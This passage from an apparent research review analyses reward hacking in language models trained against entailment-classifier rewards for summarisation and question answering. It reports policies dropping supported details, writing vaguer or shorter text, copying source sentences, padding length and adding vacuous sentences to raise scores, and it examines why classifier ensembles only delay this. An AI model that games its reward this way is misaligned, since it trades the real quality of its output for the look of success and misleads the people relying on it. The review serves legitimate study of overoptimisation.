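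The size of the anchor could determine which summary the ideal policy produces more often. Suppose the classifier gives a full summary 0.5 and a half-length version 0.9. At α = 0.2, this difference raises the odds of the short version over the full one by a factor of 10.5. If a large anchor produces the full summary 100 times as often as the short one, the ideal policy still produces it about 9.5 times as often. If a small anchor produces it only five times as often, the ideal policy produces the short version 2.1 times as often as the full one.

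Pairing a policy of one size with an anchor of another would separate the two explanations.

| Policy | Anchor used in the penalty | Expected if the policy's size matters | Expected if the anchor's size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 11 billion | Short summaries | Normal length |
| 11 billion | 220 million | Normal length | Short summaries |

Such an experiment would need a control, because the policy and the anchor would no longer be identical at the start, and the penalty alone would push the policy to imitate the anchor. A second pair of runs with the penalty but no entailment reward would measure that effect. A simpler test, which needs no training, would be to shorten a set of summaries and check whether the small anchor penalises the short versions less than the large one does.

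A third possibility is that the settings did not suit the small model, since the 24-run search used only the 11-billion-parameter policy. The main results of Roit and colleagues partly support this. They include another 220-million-parameter policy, which sampled at a temperature of 0.3 because training at this size was unstable. The classifier accepted 79.90% of its summaries, compared with 52.44% for the supervised model of the same size, and the average length fell only from 20.52 tokens to 17.72. The table also gives 17.72 for the 11-billion-parameter policy, which may be a coincidence or an error. If the figure is correct for the small policy, a policy of this size can raise its acceptance rate substantially without collapsing.

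The test also shows that the behaviour changed somewhere between 220 and 770 million parameters and differed little above that range. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected overoptimisation, because their smallest policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) cites RLEF as evidence that a single metric can make training unstable, and says that RLEF needs a reward model the size of a large language model. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because Roit and colleagues varied the size of the policy and its anchor but used the same 11-billion-parameter classifier throughout and did not test a smaller one.

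### What changed when the verdict changed

To see how the policy achieved higher scores, Roit and colleagues tracked its summaries of 200 validation articles through training. They saved the α = 0.2 policy every 4,000 steps and examined 60 of the summaries whose classifier label changed from one version to the next. Most switched labels only once, from "not entailed" to "entailed", and the main participants and main clause usually stayed the same. Some summaries changed in more than one way, so the categories overlap.

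| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a detail such as a place, time or cause | 27 | Two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people arrested |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" became astronauts who "returned to Earth" |
| Changed the claim | 16 | An official calling Boko Haram no longer a threat became an official denying that it was behind a mosque attack |
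| Replaced one participant or detail with another | 8 | The man who swore at football fans alongside the manager went from Aaron Lennon to Gary Caldwell |

The changed claims are the most likely to be real improvements. The new sentence about Boko Haram is as specific as the old one and gives a death toll, so the policy did not raise the reward by saying less. If the article supports the new claim, training corrected an error. Replacing a participant can also correct an error, but in the football example the classifier accepted the original version with Lennon and rejected the new one with Caldwell. Training can make individual summaries worse even when it raises the average reward.

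Whether an omission or a broader description improves a summary depends on the article. If the article does not mention Florida, "returned to Earth" removes an invention. If it reports a landing somewhere else, the change is a partial repair, because the summary is consistent with the article but less informative than one with the correct place. Only if the article does mention Florida is the change plainly exploitation, because the policy has dropped a supported detail to get a higher score from a classifier that failed to confirm it.

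The arrest example shows how a policy can correct one detail while needlessly dropping another. The boy who died at the water park is three years old in the first version and four in the second. If the article gives his age as four, that change alone could have reversed the classifier's verdict, and the policy would have had no need to drop the grounds for the arrest.

Studying flips also biases the sample towards improvements. When the classifier is right both before and after an omission, the old summary contained something unsupported and the new one does not. The least noticeable harmful omissions do not change the verdict. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.9, deleting one of five supported details raises *p* from 0.59 to 0.66. The policy gains reward, but both values are above the threshold of 0.5, so the study would not include the change. The 27 omissions therefore provide little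 evidence of how often the policy dropped supported details.

The choice of policy also matters. Summaries were 7% shorter than the anchor's at α = 0.2 and 18% shorter at α = 0.1, but nobody has examined flips for the α = 0.1 policy. The most useful follow-up would be to check every deleted detail, flipped or not, against its article.

### Current language models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of RLEF, or a run that trains a current language model to summarise with a single entailment classifier as its reward. One reason may be the compute required, since the 24 runs in the sweep took 1,088 chip-days on Google's TPUs. Another may be that researchers have turned to other rewards or training methods. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO to reward matching topics and suitable length. *Enhancing Faithfulness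 in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains Llama and other models on good and bad examples, and uses the consistency checker AlignScore only for evaluation.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026), which trained Qwen models to summarise dialogues with GRPO, provides some related evidence about single rewards. A 3-billion-parameter model rewarded for BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the reference, reached a BERTScore of 83.10 and a ROUGE-1 of 47.21. Adding a ROUGE reward left BERTScore almost unchanged at 83.22 but raised ROUGE-1 to 58.00. Very different summaries can thus get nearly the same score on one metric, and training on that metric alone does not favour the better ones.

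*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closer parallel to omission. In it, a model condenses several kinds of data about a user into a short text. One of the rewards was the log probability of a label in a prediction task. This has the same form as the RLEF reward, but the label concerns the user's behaviour rather than entailment. The researchers found this reward particularly prone to hacking. The summaries concentrated on the user's activities, which affected the prediction most, and included little from the other sources.

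Current models would also start out more consistent. Ye and colleagues measured AlignScore on XSum articles before any training for consistency. BART, trained on XSum's references, scored 61.9, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that was only instructed to summarise scored 86.1. Much of RLEF's gain on XSum may have come from undoing what the anchor had learned from unsupported references. Like the supervised model on TL;DR, a model without that training has fewer errors to correct, so further increases in its reward would be more likely to come from omission, vaguer wording or the classifier's mistakes.

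## What human readers found in the trained summaries

Roit and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from their RLEF policies, because training could raise a classifier's score without making the summaries more accurate. The raters found that training had improved accuracy, but that far fewer summaries were accurate than expected from the classifier's score.

### Ratings of the RLEF summaries

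The study used 100 articles from XSum's test set. Three raters, from a pool of 11 who had completed a short training round, answered four yes/no questions about each summary:

- Comprehension: can the reader understand it?
- Attribution: does the article support everything in it?
- Salience: does it capture a main idea of the article?
- Conciseness: does it contain only necessary details?

Attribution means the same as factual consistency. Roit and colleagues told the raters to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers next to the share of summaries that the classifier accepted. The classifier's figures cover all roughly 11,000 test articles.

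| Summaries | Accepted by the classifier | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 63.93 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered training data | 74.54 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.17 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.66 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| XSum references | not reported | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

With the weaker KL penalty (α = 0.1), the model scored 31 points above the anchor with the classifier and 29 points above it with the human raters. With the stronger penalty, the gains were 19 and 12 points. Filtering the training data raised the classifier's score by 11 points but the raters' score by only 4. Comprehension was at least 96% throughout, so none of these models had started to write garbled text.

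If a reward is being overoptimised, human gains should shrink as optimisation continues. The raters' score rose by 0.6 points for each point gained on the classifier between the anchor and the α = 0.2 policy, and by 1.5 points from that policy to the other. The samples are too small to establish that the rate increased, but the raters' score showed no sign of peaking.

The published 95% confidence intervals for attribution are about ±5 points. They are calculated as if the 300 answers for each model were independent, but raters who read the same summary tend to agree. All three raters gave the same attribution answer for 60% of the examples, compared with about 32% expected if they answered independently at the overall "yes" rate of about 35%. In the worst case, where the raters always agree, each model would have only 100 independent answers, and the margin on a difference between two models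 would be about ±13 points. The 29-point gain would still exceed that margin, but the 12-point gain would not.

Roit and colleagues do not report the classifier's score on the 100 rated articles alone. Chance differences between those articles and the full test set could shift the comparison by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap at α = 0.1. Part of that gap comes from the strict instructions, which had raters answer "no" if even a single word was unsupported.

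### The errors that remained

A rough calculation suggests which errors training removed. Suppose the classifier accepts every summary the raters consider supported. Any other summaries it accepts must then contain errors it missed, and all those it rejects must contain errors it caught.

| Summaries | Supported (%) | Errors missed (%) | Errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 27.3 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
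| Filtered training data | 31.3 | 43.2 | 25.5 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 16.8 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

By this estimate, the α = 0.1 policy eliminated most of the errors that the classifier could catch and produced supported summaries instead. The share of summaries with errors that the classifier missed hardly changed. In practice, the classifier probably rejects some supported summaries, in which case it caught fewer errors than the table shows and missed more.

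Even without that assumption, if the 100 articles are typical, at most 43% of the anchor's summaries that the classifier accepted were supported, compared with at least 54% for the α = 0.1 policy. This share would have fallen if the policy had raised its score mainly by getting the classifier to accept unsupported summaries. However, the classifier accepted nearly all of the policy's summaries, so its verdict had become almost useless for telling the supported ones from the unsupported ones.

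In 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy, a majority of raters found something the article did not support. Roit and colleagues read the phrases the raters had marked and found that the fault in 28 of the 39 was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role that was not in the article. Five summaries contradicted the article and another five contained major inventions. The reward classifier had accepted most of the summaries with small additions.

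In one example, the article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues say he was an ambassador, so the detail was true but unsupported by the article. They suggest that the classifier may rely on facts stored in its parameters as well as on the article. If those facts include O'Malley's job, the classifier may fail to detect that the article doesn't mention it.

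If this explanation is right, such additions would be especially hard to remove. The policy and the classifier were both 11-billion-parameter T5 models, so the facts the policy tends to add may often be ones the classifier has also stored. One test would be to replace O'Malley's name with an invented one in both the article and the summary, which should lower the entailment probability if stored knowledge is the cause. Many of the 28 additions should also be true in that case, but Roit and colleagues do not report how many were.

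The classifier might also accept an addition because it sounds plausible. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which evaluates language models' summaries of clinical trials, warns that a sentence about how a drug works can get a high entailment score even if the trial record never mentions it. Across 51 summaries, entailment scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of faithfulness (0.30). Those summaries did not come from policies trained against the classifier, so this weakness does not depend on optimisation.

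Classifiers can also understate accuracy. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), which tested systems that correct their own errors, human evaluators chose "entailment" more often than the classifier did, and the classifier chose "neutral" more often. The size and direction of the gap depend on the classifier and on how strict the human evaluators are.

A summariser can also score higher on a held-out checker without a similar improvement in human ratings. Roit and colleagues tested CLIFF, a summariser trained to distinguish reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones. Its Q² score was 45.71, against 41.08 for the anchor, but the raters' attribution figures were almost equal, at 28.3% and 27.3%. RLEF's gain on Q² at α = 0.1 was about three times as large, and the raters also found an improvement in attribution.

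### Main ideas and missing details

In the salience results, the share of summaries that captured a main idea rose from 61.6% to 78.0% with RLEF. The policy is therefore unlikely to have improved its attribution score by writing summaries with almost no content. Its lower ROUGE-1 was evidently not a sign that its summaries missed what the articles were about.

None of the four questions measures how much of the important information a summary contains. "Marden's council has voted to close the town pool" should pass all four, although it omits the month, the repair bill and the court challenge. Adding the court challenge could lower its conciseness score if a rater considered it inessential. The study therefore cannot show how often the policy dropped supported details that a reader would have wanted. A coverage rating like the one Stiennon and colleagues used would have addressed this.

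The gain in conciseness, from 35.0% to 61.0%, also overlaps with the gain in attribution. Under the guidelines, an invented detail unrelated to the main idea counts against both. Deleting it improves both scores, so the two gains are not independent evidence of better summaries.

### Copying learned from human feedback

Policies can learn to copy even when their reward doesn't come from an entailment classifier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers using a reward model. During policy training, the reward model learned from up to 60,000 human judgements about which of several summaries was best. The researchers called the resulting policies "smart copiers". The table shows how often the models copied whole sentences and how many of 30 summaries per collection the researchers themselves judged accurate.

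| Model | Whole sentences copied, TL;DR | Whole sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | – | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training | – | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

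The policies copied selectively. On TL;DR, the policy trained only on human feedback began 28.3% of its summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The pretrained model also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations of the copying. The first is that training reinforced the pretrained model's occasional copies because they were accurate. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. This doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copying policy to the human-written references on 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The second is that some labellers may have checked mainly for copying because it is quick to do. Labellers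 also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summary in more than half of comparisons. The researchers' own choices matched the labellers' on only 46% of the TL;DR comparisons, where choosing at random among the four summaries would match 25% of the time.

The same reward therefore led to near-total copying when training started from one model and much less when it started from another. This supports the earlier suggestion that the anchor and the KL penalty kept RLEF policies from copying phrases on XSum. But in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, starting from a supervised model also removed most of the gain in accuracy. RLEF roughly doubled the attribution figure with little phrase copying, which suggests that an entailment reward can improve accuracy by means other than copying. The two experiments differ in their models, data and rewards, so comparing them cannot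 show how much of the difference in results the reward caused.

Annotators for *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) judged whether everything in a summary could be inferred from the article. A summary made of copied sentences will normally pass this test, so human studies of consistency also need to measure copying.

Later work that trained models on human preferences had better results. *SLiC-HF* (2023) compared four summaries for each of 100 examples: the reference, one from a supervised model, one from the same model after further supervised training, and one from a model trained on human preferences. Raters chose the preference-trained model's summary as best 73% of the time and rated that model the most factual.

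### Contrastive training on consistency scores

Human studies of contrastive training provide further evidence. In this method, a summariser writes several candidates for each source, a metric ranks them, and training teaches the model to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, add up a loss over every pair in which candidate *i* ranks above candidate *j*:

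max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ)

Here *f* is the log-probability that the model gives to a summary, adjusted for length. The loss is zero once the better candidate leads by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight on incorrect labels.)

Chern and colleagues trained models on three metrics: ROUGE, BARTScore (the log-likelihood of the summary given the source, according to a BART model) and DAE, which checks whether the source supports the grammatical relations in the summary. Each training run used only 1,000 examples. One expert annotator then judged 100 CNN/Daily Mail and 200 XSum summaries per model.

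| Training metric | Factual, CNN/Daily Mail | Relevance, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 38% | 3.25 |
| BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 51% | 3.50 |
| DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 50% | 3.29 |

The gains in factuality on CNN/Daily Mail are too large to be chance. The XSum gains of 12 and 13 points are less certain because the margin is about ±10. The comparison is with a model trained on ROUGE, so it does not show how much the consistency metrics improved the original summariser. If training on ROUGE increased errors, the table overstates the benefit of the other two metrics.

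Copying could explain much of the result on CNN/Daily Mail. Ziegler and colleagues' policy copied almost everything on that dataset, and 29 out of 30 of its summaries were accurate. Chern and colleagues do not report how much their models copied. Their models' DAE score on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 36.28 to 88.92 even when the training metric was BARTScore. Both metrics may reflect the same improvement in consistency, or both may give higher scores to copied text.

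Like RLEF's conciseness question, the relevance ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, measure whether a summary includes only important information, not whether it includes all the important information. Small differences in such ratings are also hard to trust. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) found that the reliability of rating scales depended heavily on the dataset and study design, and that asking people to pick the best and worst summaries was more reliable.

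Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, ranked candidate summaries with the same kind of classifier that RLEF uses. They report that human evaluators found the trained models' summaries more consistent and higher in quality. In one of their examples, an XSum article reports that the authorities cleared a South African game park of negligence after a cheetah injured a visitor. Before training, the summary said the woman had been "mauled to death" and had won a six-figure sum. After training, it said she had suffered injuries and "played dead". The new summary removes two serious errors but leaves out the ruling, which a reader might consider the main news.

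Zablotskaia and colleagues also observed a form of reward hacking that did not appear with RLEF. Longer summaries had slightly higher entailment scores, and some models wrote much longer summaries by repeating sentences. To counter this, they added a factor to the loss that is 1 when a summary is as long as the reference and falls to 0 when it is twice as long. RLEF's summaries had become shorter, although it used a similar classifier. Contrastive training also draws its candidates from the original summariser once, before training starts, so a model can exploit the reward in this way without repeatedly generating new summaries and being rewarded for them.

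Milder uses of an entailment classifier have also improved human ratings. *mFACE* (2022) used one on multilingual summaries to filter the training data and to choose which saved version of a model to keep. In all 19 languages from Amharic to Marathi in its results, raters gave the resulting summaries a higher average attribution score than those from a model trained on unfiltered data and chosen by ROUGE. In English, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.52, while the reference summaries scored 0.30. Without filtering, choosing the version by entailment instead of ROUGE raised the score in 17 of the 19 languages.

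Fewer human evaluations exist for newer models. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama and other language models on preferences derived from consistency metrics, they used ChatGPT instead of human readers to compare the summaries' overall quality. No published human study seems to cover a current language model trained with an entailment reward alone.

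## Training against several classifiers at once

Most of the errors that raters found in the RLEF summaries were small additions that the classifier had accepted. A second classifier might have rejected some of them. If several classifiers make different mistakes, a summary with errors must get past most of them to earn a high combined score, so the reward should be harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on three tasks, including XSum with entailment classifiers. The approach helped least on XSum, where every classifier rewarded shorter and less specific summaries.

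### Combining the scores

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same output. Eisenstein and colleagues compared four rules for combining the scores into one reward: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for cautious rules because a single member that overrates an output can still raise the mean. The minimum stays low as long as one member gives a low score, and subtracting a measure of spread lowers the reward wherever the members disagree.

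The table applies the four rules to invented entailment probabilities from five classifiers for the Marden summaries.

| Summary | Five probabilities | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Embellished | 0.95, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Near-empty | 0.99 from all five | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

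The first classifier misses the unsupported opening date and scores the informative and embellished summaries equally. All four rules correct that mistake, but they also rank the near-empty summary first. The cautious rules widen its lead over the informative summary, from 0.19 under the mean to 0.59 under the minimum. When one classifier fails to confirm a detail, that counts as disagreement, so a summary without details produces little disagreement. Cautious rules could therefore encourage omission more than the mean does, although no published experiment seems to have tested this with an entailment reward.

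Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. In the simplest case, each classifier's error is the sum of a part *c* that all the classifiers share and a part *u* of its own. The average of *J* classifiers then has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding classifiers shrinks only the second term. If the errors of any two classifiers have a correlation of ρ, the average of J classifiers is as good as J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent ones. For positive ρ, that number never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many classifiers are added. In one of the paper's tests, four learned judges performed like about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four.

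Comparing the classifiers' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. If a summary's true quality were 0.2 lower and every classifier's error 0.2 higher, all the scores would be the same. Disagreement between classifiers therefore indicates only their individual errors. Detecting shared errors requires human labels or some other outside check.

### Two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model on ANLI five times with different seeds, which gave 25 entailment classifiers per size. A pretraining-seed ensemble combines classifiers from different pretraining runs, while a fine-tuning-seed ensemble combines classifiers from the same pretraining run.

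| Classifier | Accuracy on validation data |
|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 86.7% |
| 770 million | 88.3% |
| 3 billion | 91.3% |
| T5-XXL, the judge | 92.9% |

The first three figures are averages over 25 classifiers, with standard deviations of 1.2 points or less. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 that had been trained on XSum's reference summaries.

For TL;DR, the researchers built reward models in the same way from human preferences. The 3-billion-parameter models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of them picked the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% if they came from the same run. Changing the pretraining seed therefore adds more diversity than changing only the fine-tuning seed.

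On TL;DR, the more diverse ensemble did better. When each reward was used to select the best of 64 summaries, the T5-XXL judge preferred the selected summary to the supervised model's in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards. Other ways of combining the rewards gave similar results, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

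Reinforcement learning widened the gap. The next table gives the judge's average score for TL;DR policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models, again with the mean.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

At the weakest penalty, the single reward model and the fine-tuning-seed ensemble had passed their peak, while the pretraining-seed ensemble was still improving. When its members had 220 million parameters, even the pretraining-seed ensemble overoptimised, and the judge's score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 over the last step. Diversity seems to delay overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

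### Shorter summaries and fewer numbers on XSum

The paper reports XSum results for reinforcement learning only; its best-of-*n* results cover TL;DR and a chat assistant. On XSum, both kinds of ensemble did slightly better than single classifiers and differed little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that a reward for factuality alone lets every policy find the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

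The researchers trained policies against a pretraining-seed ensemble of 770-million-parameter classifiers and against each of its members separately, tracking the summaries during training to see what the policies had learned. In every run, the summaries quickly became shorter and numbers became rarer. The measurements do not distinguish numbers that the article supports from invented ones, but some of the missing numbers would probably have been errors, because XSum's references teach a model to add unsupported facts.

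The speed of the change is surprising because Roit and colleagues' policy, which was the same size, kept its summaries close to their original length. The tracked runs used a weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03 rather than the 0.11 that corresponds to RLEF at α = 0.1. If the reward was log *p*, as in RLEF, this raises the exponent on *p* in the ideal policy from 9 to 33. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.9, the ideal policy would then favour three details over five by a factor of about 1,100 instead of 6.7. The classifiers were also much smaller than RLEF's and may have assigned lower probabilities to supported details. No experiment has separated the effects of the penalty and the classifiers, but these runs are the closest evidence of what happens with a weaker penalty than any Roit and colleagues tried.

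The preference-trained summariser in the same paper changed in the opposite direction. Its TL;DR summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. The human preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. These measurements come from the setting that received the judge's highest score in the table above, 2.04. Lists made up roughly 8% of responses in the preference data but about half of the trained chat assistant's answers. In each case, the ensemble reinforced a tendency its members shared.

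The small improvement on XSum is also hard to interpret, because the T5 judge was trained on the same ANLI examples as the classifiers in the reward and may have accepted the same errors. On the other two tasks, the researchers added a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on the reward models' data, which detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge. They did not use it on XSum, and no human rated the XSum summaries. Like Q², the T5 judge cannot detect a loss of informativeness.

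### Why the classifiers agreed

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to where the classifiers in an ensemble disagree. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which it is undecided between labels. Classifiers trained with different seeds place this boundary slightly differently, so their disagreement near it is a useful sign of uncertainty. But training the policy can push its outputs far from the boundary, into regions unlike the classifiers' training examples, where all the classifiers may confidently make the same error. The researchers suggest using uncertainty measures that account for an output's distance from the training data.

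This explanation fits the overlong TL;DR summaries better than the short XSum ones. If a reward model's score keeps rising as a summary doubles in length, the score is probably wrong. But classifiers correctly accept a short summary that the article entails, as with the two-word summaries in AgreeSum, so adding more classifiers does not remove the incentive to write short summaries.

However, an ensemble can change which supported details a policy drops. Suppose the informative summary's five details are all supported, and each of five classifiers assigns *q* = 0.5 to a different detail and *q* = 0.99 to the other four. With log *p* as the reward and α = 0.1, training against a single classifier makes omitting the detail with *q* = 0.5 512 times more attractive, and omitting any other detail 1.1 times more attractive. Training against the mean of the five log probabilities makes omitting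 any detail 3.7 times more attractive. The total gain from removing all five details is the same in both cases.

The ensemble's advantage in preserving information then depends on how often the anchor omits details. If the anchor omits each detail once in 100 summaries, the ideal policy keeps 4.8 details on average with the ensemble and 4.1 with one classifier. If the anchor omits each detail once in ten summaries, the figures are 3.5 and 3.6, so the ensemble has no advantage. The calculation assumes that the classifiers judge details independently and are never uncertain about the same detail, which favours the ensemble.

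### More varied members

Classifiers that differ only in their seeds still share an architecture and training examples, so a more varied set might do better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close, and uses this to show why averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But the proof measures closeness on the starting model's outputs, so errors that are rare in those outputs count for little, even though training could make them common.

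Experiments on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, gave mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward rose more smoothly with an ensemble of evaluators than with a single one, but late in training accuracy still fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Afrin and Shihab found that, in best-of-32 selection, five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the judges' scores reliably beat the mean. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

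Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes this method as more reliable on unfamiliar outputs, and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses an average of six reward models as a baseline for training from human feedback. No published study seems to have trained a summariser against weight-averaged entailment classifiers.

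In the closest later test on summaries, Ye and colleagues combined Laban and colleagues' sentence-level entailment method with a checker that measured how similar the summary's meaning was to the source's. For each source, a model generated two similar summaries, and the researchers used each checker to pick the better one. They removed the pairs on which the checkers disagreed, about 29% to 37% of the XSum pairs. They then used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, to train the model to make the chosen summary more likely than the other. The table gives XSum scores from AlignScore, which was not used in training, for pairs made up of each model's two most likely summaries.

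| Model | Before training | Similarity only | Entailment only | Both | Both, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

The filtered combination beat the entailment checker alone for all four models, though by only 0.4 points for DeepSeek. On TL;DR, it did so for three of the four. BART gained from the filter and GPT-J from the second checker, so the source of the benefit varied by model.

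These models learned from pairs they had written before training, so they had less chance to find the checkers' weaknesses than a policy has in reinforcement learning. In early trials, Ye and colleagues used checkers' scores directly as a reward, but models often lost existing abilities unless both the model and the checker were large.

Even under this milder pressure, the summaries lost detail. For each collection, ChatGPT compared summaries of 500 sources from before and after training. It preferred the earlier summaries in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 61% to 39%. From its stated reasons, the researchers concluded that the trained models had left out details to reduce the risk of inconsistency. They considered some of those details unnecessary, but no human readers checked which ones mattered.

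## Experiments that change what the reward pays for

The experiments that have gone furthest in changing which behaviour is rewarded concern question answering, not summarisation. In some, a model answers from passages retrieved by a search system. In others, it answers an open-ended question from memory, and a checker then looks for evidence on the web. The results are relevant here because each checker estimates whether a text supports a statement, as an entailment classifier does in a summarisation reward.

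Pham and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They trained two Qwen3.5 models and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from RAGTruth and from ASQA, a collection of factual questions that need long answers. They tested the models on both collections and on three others not used in training. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classifies as supported by the passages.

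### Why copying pays

In this study, a word counts as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has *n* sentences and a share ρ of them are copied. The checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The number of supported sentences is then nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a, and dividing by *n* gives the reward:

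R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises linearly with the share of copied sentences. In answers that Qwen3.5-9B wrote to ASQA questions before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones, so s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958. At these rates, an answer without copied sentences earns 0.85 on average, a half-copied answer 0.90 and a fully copied answer 0.96. To earn 0.96 without copying, the model would have to cut the rejection rate of its own sentences from 15.3% to 4.2%.

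The checker is right to favour copied sentences. Human annotators of RAGTruth found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. A more accurate checker would therefore still reward copying, just as a perfect entailment classifier would still accept the near-empty summary of the Marden article.

The checker also accepts authored sentences more often when their wording is close to the source's. Pham and colleagues excluded authored sentences that added nothing to the question and divided the rest into thirds by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar. Even without training, choosing the highest-reward answer out of eight increased copying for every model and collection they examined.

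### What each defence led to

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after training on this reward. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker would accept with only the question as premise, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table gives vacuous sentences as a share of supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the model's response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Ye and colleagues used on summaries, trained the model on pairs of its own answers, ranked by the reward.

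| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Words copied (%) | Length in words | Refusals (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
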